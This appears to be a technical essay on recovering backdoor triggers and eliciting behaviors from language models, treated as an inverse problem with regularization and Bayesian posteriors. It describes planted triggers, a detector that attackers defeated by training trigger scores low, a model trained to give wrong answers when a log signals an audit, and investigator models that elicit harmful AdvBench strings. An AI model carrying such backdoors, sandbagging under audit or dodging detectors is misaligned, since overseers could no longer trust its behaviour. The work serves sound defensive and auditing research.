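The organizers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target strings. Some of the targets were harmful computer commands. Entrants received the models' weights from before and after the planting, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

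Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that the organizers used. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted prompt. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submitted prompts matched the planted triggers. Both used BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Output matches target | Prompt matches planted trigger |
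|---|---|---|
| Best of the three standard methods on each score | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | Not given | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team could thus produce nearly every target, but its prompts were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences. The team's account, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), confirms that no entrant identified the intended triggers. The entrants failed even though they had far more evidence than a yes-or-no answer.

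Many planted triggers were not the best prompts for their targets. Straznickas and colleagues started a search from known triggers to see if swapping tokens could make the target more probable. The search found no improvement for about 33% of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier practice version. For the rest, maximizing the likelihood leads away from the planted trigger.

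With evil twins, the original prompt almost always fit the responses better than the twin did, because the responses had been sampled from it. In the Challenge, by contrast, the organizers chose each target string and trained the model to produce it after the trigger. This training makes the target probable after the trigger, but other prompts can make it even more probable.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores may grow with model size, because more parameters allow more ways to encode a trigger. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin et al., 2025) adds a verification step to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that have similar effects. This step tests candidates with reworded prompts and small alterations, which provides more evidence than a single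 target string.

### Why later searches succeeded

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had much more success with a different approach. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they tested a scanner on 41 models that repeat a hateful sentence whenever the prompt contains a certain five-token tag. The scanner has no information about the tag or the sentence.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations. Models often reproduce their training examples in these continuations, including some with the tag. The scanner collects fragments that recur and checks them for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment is low, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's usual response. The scanner then tests whether the ten best candidates change the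 model's behavior.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A count of the best candidates listed in the paper gives:

| Best candidate | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Exactly the planted tag | 25 |
| A working string that clearly overlaps with the tag | 9 |
| A working string that barely resembles the tag | 2 |
| A string that doesn't work | 5 |

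The two strings that barely resemble the tag both start with the same punctuation mark as the tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this mark alone was enough to set off the behavior in one small model, so it may also explain why these two strings work.

They also tried random selections of the tag's tokens. In their smallest model, a single token triggered the behavior about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens usually did. Since parts of the tag also triggered the behavior, the behavior alone didn't identify the planted tag. The scanner recovered the tag so often because the models had memorized it, which narrowed the search from all possible strings to the fragments that the model had reproduced.

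Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the tag, which favored memorization. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in its own backdoor, for which about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

Changes in a model's weights are another source of evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. For every token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' processing of that token. It then looks for the token whose score is most unusual compared with harmless versions of the same model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token belonged to the trigger phrase.

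The method recovers a single token rather than the whole trigger phrase, and an attacker who knows about it can defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed on all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time. Khilar expects that planting one trigger makes similar phrases work too, so recovering the exact string would be ill-posed. For this reason, Khilar calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token".

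Bullwinkel et al. and Khilar both rely on traces of the training that planted the trigger. These traces can help an auditor who suspects tampering, but they are less useful for unwanted behavior that nobody planted, because there may be no trigger phrase to recover.

### What should count as one answer?

If thousands of strings have the same effect, a tester may not care which one they recover. They can define an equivalence relation, which sorts all prompts into non-overlapping classes, and check whether the whole preimage falls into one class. If it does, the answer is unique up to that equivalence.

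Very broad or very narrow classes of equivalent prompts aren't useful. If all prompts with the same verdict count as equivalent, the answer is always unique but adds nothing beyond the fact that these prompts cause the behavior. If prompts are equivalent only when they give exactly the same output probabilities, nearly every class contains a single prompt.

An incident investigator may need the exact string, but the verdict doesn't determine it. A backdoor's trigger may not be a single exact string. In experiments reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative trigger words worked as well as the planted ones, and the trigger's position made little difference. A model can also have several planted triggers that don't weaken one another, according to *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). *You Are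 the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger consists of pieces spread across a conversation.

Paraphrases seem a more natural class, but similarity of meaning alone doesn't sort prompts into classes. Suppose we group any two prompts whose embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.9. Prompt A can then be grouped with B, and B with C, even when the cosine between A and C is as low as 0.62. We therefore have to draw the boundaries between classes ourselves, and moving them slightly can change the number of answers.

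Prompts with similar meanings can also have different effects. For example, GPT-4's readable suggestions usually matched the original prompts' effects less closely than the evil twins did. When prompts with different meanings have the same effect, like the two prompts for "over the lazy dog", the preimage contains at least two classes.

Grouping prompts by meaning works best when the behavior depends on meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, a trigger that a theme describes more accurately than any single string. To detect this backdoor, they trained a second model to match the first one's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The average difference for trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above that for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses.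 The highest-scoring prompts can reveal the theme to an auditor who knows nothing about the trigger beforehand.

A strategy is a broader class of prompts, such as all prompts that ask the model to play a character. A short list of strategies may be more useful to a developer than millions of strings. Several strategies can produce the same behavior, so Li and colleagues reward diversity when they train their investigators. People may also disagree about whether two prompts use the same strategy, and an evil twin may not use a recognizable strategy.

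Grouping prompts by the internal mechanism that produces the behavior would depend less on such judgments. To test whether two prompts belong together, researchers could disable the components that one relies on and see whether the other also stops producing the behavior. They would also have to check that the model still behaves normally on unrelated prompts, since disabling enough components stops any behavior.

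There is some evidence that different prompts produce the same behavior through shared mechanisms. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with planted triggers that switch the output to another language. They compared the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice. Between three and six heads were in both groups (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43).

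*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) suggests the opposite. It studies an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, in which a trigger switches the output from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the hidden states still identified English through the middle and later layers. The trigger's signal therefore seems to travel separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. Both findings can be correct, because one attention head can carry several signals. So whether the trigger and an ordinary request for French share a mechanism depends on whether we compare heads or signals.

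In the Trojan Detection Challenge, Straznickas and colleagues found triggers faster when they started the search from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes in only one to three steps. This suggests that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model, perhaps because the organizers planted them all in the same way. However, Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often followed different pathways through a model.

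Two prompts can activate the same internal features even if those features don't cause the behavior, so similar internal activity is not enough to show a shared mechanism. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some features separated prompts with a trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but disabling many of them rarely stopped the behavior. Similarly, Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A tester has to intervene on the model to find out whether the shared features cause the behavior. Most of this evidence comes from planted triggers, and prompts for behaviors that nobody planted may have less in common.

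## What does regularization fix, and what does it assume?

If thousands of prompts produce a behavior, a tester who wants a single answer has to prefer some prompts to others. Regularization adds such a preference to an ill-posed problem to make its answer stable. Mathematicians developed it for numerical unknowns, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and its guarantees are strongest for unknowns of that kind.

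### An example with two numbers

Suppose we want two numbers, x₁ and x₂, but our instrument shows x₁ and only a hundredth of x₂. The forward map K is the matrix diag(1, 0.01). If the readings are 1 and 0.01, the solution is (1, 1). If the second reading is too high by 0.02, we divide 0.03 by 0.01 and get (1, 3), so an error of 0.02 in the data becomes an error of 2 in x₂.

Tikhonov regularization, which Andrei Tikhonov introduced in 1963, chooses the x that minimizes

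‖Kx − y‖² + α‖x‖²

where y is the data. The first term is the misfit, which measures how badly x explains the data. The second is a penalty, here the squared length of x, and α > 0 sets its weight. For a reading y that equals k times the unknown, the minimizer is

x = ky / (k² + α)

With α = 0 this is the ordinary solution, y/k. Setting α = 0.0001 hardly affects x₁, for which k² = 1, but it doubles the denominator for x₂, for which k² is also 0.0001:

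| | x₂ from the correct reading | x₂ from the wrong reading | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| α = 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The error now has half the effect, but this stability comes with a bias, since x₂ comes out as 0.5 instead of 1 even when the reading is correct. The regularized answer of 1.5 is closer to the truth than 3, though partly by luck. If the reading had been too low by 0.02, the method would have given −0.5, hardly better than the −1 we would get without it.

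Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, splits the total error in the same way. One part comes from errors in the data and grows as α shrinks, and the other is the bias, which shrinks with α. If the second reading is off by at most δ, the error in x₂ is at most

(α + 0.01δ) / (α + 0.0001)

For δ = 0.02, this limit falls from 2 towards 1 as α grows. The error in the reading can be larger than its true value, so in the worst case the best choice is to ignore the reading and set x₂ to zero. A very large α would make x₁ inaccurate too. For δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 without regularization and 0.55 with α = 0.0001, so the same α now does harm.

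### What the theory guarantees

For linear problems, Clason proves two main results about Tikhonov regularization:

- For any fixed α > 0 there is exactly one minimizer, and an error of size δ in the data moves it by at most δ/√α. The regularized problem is therefore well-posed.
- If the noise vanishes, and α goes to zero slowly enough that δ²/α also goes to zero, the minimizers converge to the solution of the original problem with the smallest penalty.

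The second result is needed because stability alone doesn't make a method useful. For example, a method that always returns zero is stable. Schönlieb and Shumaylov therefore list convergence as a separate requirement, alongside existence, uniqueness and stability.

The convergence result also shows where the assumption enters. If we know only that x₁ + x₂ = 2, penalizing squared length selects (1, 1), although (2, 0) fits the data just as well. More measurements of the sum would never correct a wrong choice, because the choice comes entirely from the penalty.

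To choose α, people often use Morozov's discrepancy principle, which sets α to the largest value that keeps ‖Kx − y‖ within a factor slightly above 1 of the noise level δ. Even the true solution misses the noisy data by up to δ, so a much closer fit would mean fitting the noise. In the example, with δ = 0.02 and a factor of 1.1, the wrong reading of 0.03 gives α ≈ 0.000275 and x₂ ≈ 0.8. If the reading had been too low by 0.02, the principle would have given α ≈ 0.02 and an x₂ of almost zero.

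The principle requires a known noise level. According to a theorem that Clason attributes to Bakushinskii, no rule that uses only the data can guarantee convergence if the original problem is unstable. Such rules often work anyway, because real noise is rarely as unfavorable as the theorem allows. The theorem does not cover finite problems, so strictly it doesn't apply to prompts of limited length. But a tester who doesn't know how noisy the data are will still struggle to decide how closely to fit them.

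### Penalties on prompts

For behavior elicitation, the natural misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prompt elicits the behavior, so a prompt that always works has a misfit of zero. The penalty can take several forms.

The most common penalty is for implausibility under a language model, also called a fluency penalty. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) uses a weighted sum of the negative log-probabilities of the desired answer and the prompt, with weights that sum to one. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) subtract λ times the prompt's cross-entropy, which is its average negative log-probability per token, from the objective. According to *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018), if the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior and has a weight of one, the minimizer is the most probable solution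 given the data. With any other weight, the prior counts for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule.

A length penalty makes shorter prompts score better. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) looks for the shortest prompt that makes a model write a given text exactly. It divides the length of the text by the length of the prompt, and counts the text as memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 1.

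A tester can also penalize distance from a reference prompt. For nonlinear problems, Clason uses the squared distance from a point chosen in advance, and the guaranteed speed of convergence holds only if that point is already close to the solution. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) sets a hard limit on how far the text can change. In a test with 500 short stories, the search may rewrite only one sentence of each story to make a different next word more likely.

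Penalties can favor features that nobody meant to reward. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* describes a penalty on a signal's total rise and fall that often turns a smooth ramp into a staircase, even though both have the same penalty. Length penalties have a similar problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that one published four-token prompt for a 12-token quotation contains the quotation's opening words. The prompt is short partly because it includes part of the answer, so it is weaker evidence of memorization than its 3-to-1 ratio of quotation length to prompt length suggests. Graham and colleagues found that measuring fluency with cross-entropy favors generic sentences and repeated words, so they reject prompts that are too predictable as well as prompts that are too strange.

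Plausible prompts also tend to fit less well. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search for evil twins, the resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens. But in 70 of 100 cases, the search without the penalty found a prompt closer in effect to the original. Removing about 15,000 mostly non-English tokens from the vocabulary of 32,000 made no significant difference to the fit, apparently because the search could find equally effective nonsense among pieces of English words.

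### Which guarantees survive for strings?

A language model is a nonlinear map, and a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The linear and nonlinear columns below follow Clason, and the entries in the last column hold because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length.

| Guarantee | Linear problem | Nonlinear problem | Prompts of limited length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best solution exists | Yes | Yes, under mild conditions | Yes |
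| It is unique | Yes | Not always | Yes, unless prompts tie |
| Small data errors change it little | Yes | If it is unique | It stays the same or changes to another prompt |
| It converges to a minimum-penalty solution as noise vanishes | Yes, if α is suitable | Yes, but there may be several | Yes, if λ shrinks more slowly than the errors |
| Some α or λ satisfies the discrepancy principle | Under mild conditions | Not always | Not always |

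For prompts, stability depends on the top-scoring prompt's lead over the runner-up. If the estimated log elicitation probability of every prompt is off by at most ε, the top-scoring prompt stays first as long as its lead is more than 2ε, because the errors can change the gap between two prompts by at most 2ε.

The convergence guarantee has a similar explanation. Suppose two prompts fit equally well but their penalties differ by Δ. The more plausible one is sure to be selected only if λΔ is greater than 2ε, so ε has to shrink faster than λ. In the limit, the method selects the most plausible of the best-fitting prompts. An incident investigator can't assume that the user typed this prompt, because people also type prompts that work less well.

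All these guarantees apply to the true minimizer, which a search may not find. Clason calls this gap between theory and practice an open problem, because gradient methods generally find only local minima. Thompson and colleagues ran the same search 60 times from different random prompts, trying to maximize the activation of a single neuron in Pythia-12B. The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

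A penalty also doesn't supply missing evidence. Graham and colleagues planted password triggers in three models and searched for them with Thompson and colleagues' method. The search found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found the passwords of two or three tokens, probably because a partly correct password gave it no improvement to follow. The ordinary search also failed on a model that deliberately gives wrong answers when a system log indicates an audit. But when they gave the search a signal from the hidden states, learned from examples of the trigger, its prompts produced the behavior nearly every time.

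### The selected prompt jumps

The toy model shows what happens as the weight of the penalty changes. We give each prompt the score

log(elicitation probability) + λ × log(prior)

and select the prompt with the highest score. Two prompts tie when the difference in their log elicitation probabilities equals λ times the opposite difference in their log priors. For C and D, this gives λ = log(0.99/0.5) / log(0.0099/0.0001) = 0.149. The other ties follow in the same way:

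| λ | Selected prompt | Prior | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.149 | D | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.149 to 1.77 | C | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 1.77 to 2.00 | B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Above 2.00 | A | 0.90 | 0.0001 |

In the linear example, a slightly larger α made x₂ slightly smaller. Here, most changes in λ have no effect, but a tiny change at 1.77 replaces a prompt that works half the time with one that works once in a hundred.

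Errors in the data can cause the same jump. At λ = 1.75, C leads B by 0.05. If a tester runs B 1,000 times and it produces the behavior 11 times instead of the expected 10, B's score rises by about 0.1 and B wins. At λ = 1, where the score corresponds to Bayes' rule, C leads by 1.7, and the estimated rate for every prompt could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 without changing the winner. So regularization always selects an answer, but that answer is robust only if λ is far from any value where the winner changes. The tester can check this by varying λ and the estimates.

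A tester who finds λ hard to interpret can set a limit on the fit or the penalty instead. The residual method selects the solution with the smallest penalty among those that fit well enough. If the elicitation probability must be at least 0.1, the method selects C, which is more plausible than D. Ivanov regularization selects the best-fitting solution among those whose penalty is below a limit, such as a maximum prompt length.

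For many linear problems these methods are equivalent to Tikhonov regularization with a suitable α, but *On convergence and convergence rates for Ivanov and Morozov regularization* (2018) notes that the equivalence can fail without convexity. It fails in the toy model if B's elicitation probability is 0.005 instead of 0.01. B then doesn't win for any λ, because C beats it when λ is below about 2.09 and A beats it when λ is above 1.70. But B is still the best of the prompts whose prior is at least 0.01, so Ivanov regularization would find it.

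Limits don't remove the jumps either. If the required elicitation probability is 0.5, the residual method would switch to D when the estimate for C is 0.49. *The Residual Method for Regularizing Ill-Posed Problems* (2009) notes that, unlike Tikhonov regularization, this method isn't stable for nonlinear problems in general.

Searches on a real model show similar jumps. Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B write "dog", excluding prompts that contained the word. They scored each prompt by how far the logit for "dog" exceeded the next highest. They had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so they tried eight values between 0.1 and 10 and reported the full range of results. The three most fluent prompts are nearly identical phrases about animals that startle or annoy people. The next most fluent begins with "canine" and shares almost no words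 with them. According to their figures, the switch comes at a λ of about 2.7. But the results combine two runs, so the two kinds of prompt may come from different searches. A better search might also find a prompt that beats both near the switch.

### Does a fluency penalty hide real failures?

A fluency penalty makes it harder to find the inputs that cause some failures. Any λ above 0.149 hides prompt D, the most effective one in the toy model. Evil twins and many attack strings look like gibberish. Harmless users also type odd things, such as misspelled words and fragments of pasted text. Thompson and colleagues found that a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" also responds strongly to "exmaple". They note that finding this in ordinary text would take a large dataset.

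One argument for the penalty is that testers usually care most about inputs that people will actually send. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect and more likely to represent a general pattern. In the toy model, ordinary users type C 99 times as often as D. C is only half as likely to trigger the behavior, but it still causes about 50 times as many incidents, so a developer who can fix only one of them should fix C.

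This argument is convincing for accidents but not for attacks. An attacker who knows about D will use it however rarely other people type it, so a prior based on ordinary users is the wrong one for studying attacks. The penalty does less harm if the product blocks improbable text before it reaches the model, because most odd prompts then no longer produce the behavior. Melamed and colleagues mention this kind of filtering as a defense.

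Even for accidents, a language model's probabilities are only a rough guide to what users type. Pythia was trained on a broad collection of documents, so it may assign a lower probability to a hurried chat message than to a sentence from a manual. A model trained on real user messages would probably give a better estimate of what users type.

A tester who searches with several values of λ, including zero, doesn't have to choose between the two aims in advance. In the toy model, these searches can return all four prompts, and the tester can then decide which matter. If only the searches with a strong fluency penalty fail, an odd prompt may still trigger the behavior every time.

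## Is a probability distribution over prompts a more stable answer?

A regularized search returns one prompt, and a small error can replace it with a completely different one. The Bayesian alternative is to give every prompt a probability. The posterior over prompts is

posterior(x) = prior(x) × elicitation probability(x) / Z

where Z, the evidence, is the sum of prior × elicitation probability over all prompts. Dividing by Z makes the posterior sum to one. Z is also the overall probability of the behavior: if we draw a prompt from the prior and run the model once, the behavior occurs with probability Z.

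In the toy model, Z is 0.00604:

| Prompt | Prior | Elicitation probability | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1.5% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 14.9% |
| C | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.00495 | 82.0% |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 1.6% |

If the prior is each prompt's share of what users type, C causes 82% of incidents. A and D cause about equally many, A because many people type it and D because it nearly always triggers the behavior.

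A distribution is also more stable when two prompts are almost equally probable. Suppose their posterior probabilities are 41% and 40%. An error of a few percent in either elicitation probability hardly changes these posteriors, but it can change which prompt ranks first, so a search for the single most probable prompt might return either.

### Well-posedness for distributions

Stuart's *Inverse problems* (2010) presents the Bayesian approach as a form of regularization that describes all possible solutions and their relative probabilities, which is close to what an auditor wants. Stuart also adapts Hadamard's conditions to this approach by requiring that the posterior exist, be unique and be locally Lipschitz in the data. The last condition means that a small change in the data changes the posterior by at most a constant times the size of that change.

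Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, argues that the Lipschitz requirement is too strict, because recording the data on a different scale can violate it. Latz requires only continuity, as Hadamard's conditions do. An updated version of the paper, *Bayesian Inverse Problems Are Usually Well-Posed* (2023), explains that a very large class of problems is well-posed in this sense. This can often be shown without analyzing the forward map, which can be a black box. Latz also proves that the classical problem, by contrast, is ill-posed whenever there are at least two candidate solutions and the noise can take any value.

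For prompts, it is easy to prove that the posterior exists and is unique. If we fix the prior and Z is positive, the formula gives each prompt exactly one probability, and these probabilities sum to one.

A distribution over prompts doesn't settle whether any prompt causes the behavior. With greedy decoding and a deterministic judge, if no prompt with a positive prior produces the behavior, the normalizing constant Z is zero and the formula divides by zero. Under sampling, Z is almost always positive but may be around 10⁻³⁰⁰.

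A unique posterior also doesn't necessarily identify a unique prompt. If a thousand prompts are equally plausible and equally effective, each gets a probability of 0.1%, and someone investigating an incident still can't tell which one the user typed.

Latz's stability condition is about small changes in the data, but a yes-or-no verdict can't change by a small amount. A tester is more likely to get the elicitation probabilities wrong, by relying on a judge that makes mistakes or by running each prompt too few times. The tester may also have the wrong prior. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) studies both kinds of error.

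### How much error can the posterior tolerate?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each prompt's probability. If the distance is 0.1, the share of incidents caused by any one kind of prompt differs by at most ten percentage points between the two distributions.

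Sprungk bounds this distance by the prior-average error in the log-likelihood, divided by Z. For prompts, it is more convenient to work with the probabilities themselves, because the logarithm of a tiny probability can be far off when the probability is almost right, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. A similar bound is easy to derive. Let π be the prior, p the true elicitation probability and q the tester's estimate, with evidences Z and Z′. The prior-average error is

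E = Σ π(x) × |p(x) − q(x)|

We can split the difference between the two posteriors at each prompt into two parts:

πp/Z − πq/Z′ = π(p − q)/Z + πq × (1/Z − 1/Z′)

Over all prompts, the absolute values of the first part add up to E/Z. Since πq adds up to Z′, those of the second part add up to |Z′ − Z|/Z. This is also at most E/Z, because the two evidences can't differ by more than the average error. The total variation distance is half of the total, so

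distance ≤ E/Z

Exchanging the roles of p and q gives E/Z′, so we can divide by whichever evidence is larger.

The next table shows what happens in the toy model if the judge wrongly adds a small amount to A's elicitation probability and makes no other mistakes:

| Added to A's probability | A's posterior | C's posterior | Distance from true posterior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 82% | 0 | 0 |
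| 0.001 | 14% | 71% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 44% | 47% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 33% | 0.59 | 0.60 |

An error of one percentage point is enough to make A, an almost harmless prompt, look like the main cause. The bound, which here uses the larger evidence, is nearly exact. In the last row, Sprungk's version of the bound would be nearly 700 for a distance that can't exceed 1, because the logarithm of A's probability changes so much.

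The problem gets worse for rarer behaviors. If every elicitation probability in the toy model were a hundred times smaller, the true posterior would be the same, but Z would be 0.00006. The same error of 0.01 would give A 99% of the posterior. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires an average error below a tenth of Z, which is 0.0006 in the original model and 0.000006 in the one with the rarer behavior.

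Sprungk's upper bounds show only that a posterior can become more sensitive as Z falls. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds, which show that sensitivity does in general increase as Z falls.

Multiplying every elicitation probability by the same number doesn't change the posterior, because Z is multiplied by that number too. A judge that misses half of the real cases for every prompt therefore does no harm. False alarms are far more harmful, because they add probability to common prompts that rarely or never cause the behavior.

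More generally, if every estimate is within a factor f of the true elicitation probability, the distance is at most

(f − 1)/(f + 1)

however small Z is. For f = 1.1 this is about 0.05, and for f = 2 it is 0.33. But it takes many runs to estimate a small probability to within a factor of two. If a tester runs A 1,000 times, there is about a 10% chance that the behavior occurs at least once. A single occurrence puts the estimate at 0.001, ten times too high, and raises A's posterior from 1.5% to 13%.

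An incident investigator who has the exact text of a reply faces a different version of this problem, because errors in the log-probabilities of its tokens add up. If the investigator's copy of the model differs slightly from the original and makes every token's log-probability 0.01 too high, the probability of a 500-token reply will be too high by a factor of about 150. Errors that are the same for every candidate prompt cancel, but the remaining errors can reverse the ranking of the prompts. Sprungk notes that more data concentrate the posterior, which makes it more sensitive.

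The total variation distance has a drawback for prompts, since it counts moving probability from a prompt to its paraphrase as much as moving it to an unrelated prompt. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the distance between the prompts, which the tester chooses how to measure. If no two prompts are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most D times the total variation distance, so multiplying the bound above by D gives a bound on the Wasserstein distance.

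### When the prior is wrong

The prior plays the same role as the penalty in Tikhonov regularization, so an error in the prior also affects the answer. Sprungk proves that the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors. In the toy model, 2/Z is about 331, so this bound is uninformative unless the prior is correct to within 0.3 percentage points.

Suppose attackers send D, and 1% of all messages we had counted as A are really D. D's posterior rises from 1.6% to 63%, and C's falls to 31%. A developer who estimated the prior from last month's ordinary users would fix C first and leave D, the more urgent problem, unfixed.

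### Training a model to propose prompts

A posterior over 10⁹⁴ prompts is too large to write down, so in practice the answer is a set of samples. One simple way to get them is to draw a prompt from the prior, run the model once, and keep the prompt if the behavior occurs. If the judge makes no mistakes, the kept prompts are exact samples from the posterior. This takes 1/Z runs per sample on average, which is about 166 in the toy model and a billion for a behavior that occurs once in a billion runs.

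Li and colleagues do most of this work in advance, when they train their investigator models. For a target response y, the training objective has three terms:

average log P(y | x) + β₁ × entropy + β₂ × average log prior(x)

The averages are over the prompts x that the investigator proposes. The first term rewards prompts that make the target probable. The entropy is the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the investigator's probability of proposing x, so it rewards variety. The last term rewards fluency, using the target model's probability for the prompt as the prior.

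If both weights are one, the three terms combine into the average of

log [prior(x) × P(y | x) / q(x)]

which equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if q is the posterior. So the objective can't exceed log Z, and an investigator reaches this maximum only by proposing prompts in exactly their posterior proportions. Statisticians call this variational inference. If we drop the entropy term, the best investigator always proposes the same prompt, namely the one that a regularized search with λ = β₂ would select.

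Even with unit weights, the objective penalizes omissions only lightly. In the toy model, log Z is −5.11, and an investigator that proposes only C, omitting the other three prompts, scores −5.31.

Li and colleagues used smaller weights. For one set of experiments they set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes the ideal investigator propose prompts in proportion to

(P(y | x) × prior(x)^0.1)^(1/0.6)

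In the toy model, this would assign 59% probability to D, 41% to C, and almost none to A and B. That is useful for red-teaming, but of little use for learning what causes most incidents.

The training has three stages:

- **Supervised training.** They take prompts from a dataset, record the target model's greedy responses, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The investigator proposes several prompts for each target. Training then makes the more effective prompt in each pair more likely, without letting the investigator move too far from its previous version.
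- **Frank–Wolfe iteration**, named after an optimization method from 1956. They train further investigators with a penalty, λ times the log-probability that the earlier ones give to a prompt, and then average all of them.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the first stage alone would give a posterior over prompts, because each response would appear with its prompts in the right proportions. The prior would be the distribution of prompts in the dataset, and the responses would come from greedy decoding. But few ordinary prompts lead to the harmful responses that testers care about, so the investigator has to extrapolate. The prompts it proposes tend to be on the right subject but not very effective.

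The second stage makes them effective but can cause mode collapse, where the investigator concentrates on a few kinds of prompts. Some investigators learned mostly to ask the target model to repeat the target text. The third stage discourages such requests, and later investigators instead opened with a table of facts or with text that leads naturally into the target.

The weight λ in the third stage equals β₁ − β₂, so when β₁ and β₂ are both 1, λ is zero and the penalty disappears. This is the only case where the objective describes the posterior, and it lacks the main remedy for mode collapse. The algorithm also departs from the theory in the second stage, where it keeps the investigator close to its own previous version instead of a fixed prior. That version has already learned which prompts go with the target, so the target is counted more than once.

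For behaviors that can't be defined by a string, one model writes a response that meets the criterion, and a second model finds a prompt for that response. Li and colleagues also tried optimizing prompts directly for the judge's score, but this did no better than supervised training alone.

### What the success rates show

The investigators and their main target were all versions of Llama-3.1 8B. For each test case, the investigator sampled 25 prompts. These are the shares of test cases in which it succeeded:

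| Behavior | Test cases | Supervised training only | After DPO | All investigators combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Signs of psychiatric disorders | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

The harmful strings and requests come from AdvBench, a standard collection. In a separate comparison with other methods, Li and colleagues report 100% on the same 50 requests, also after the DPO stage. Adaptive Attacks, an earlier method, also reached 100%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, reached 56%, but against Llama 2 and on a different selection of requests.

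This is strong evidence that working prompts exist for nearly all of these behaviors and that an investigator can find them. It is almost no evidence about the posterior, because an investigator that used the same trick for every request could also score 100%, and that score comes from the stage that is prone to mode collapse. For misconceptions, supervised training alone got within four percentage points of the final result.

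Li and colleagues measure diversity by the investigator's entropy. On 4,096 ordinary web texts, it fell from 0.90 after supervised training to 0.40 after DPO, and was 1.43 for the combined investigators. The combined investigators' prompts were less effective on average than those from DPO alone, but the best of several was more effective, which is what a red-teamer needs. Pooling 75 prompts from three investigators also raised the success rate for misconceptions to 93%, although some of that gain may come from making three times as many attempts.

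But entropy measures only how widely the investigator spreads its proposals, not whether the probability is on the right prompts. Swapping the posterior probabilities of A and C in the toy model would leave the entropy unchanged but put nearly all the probability on the wrong prompt.

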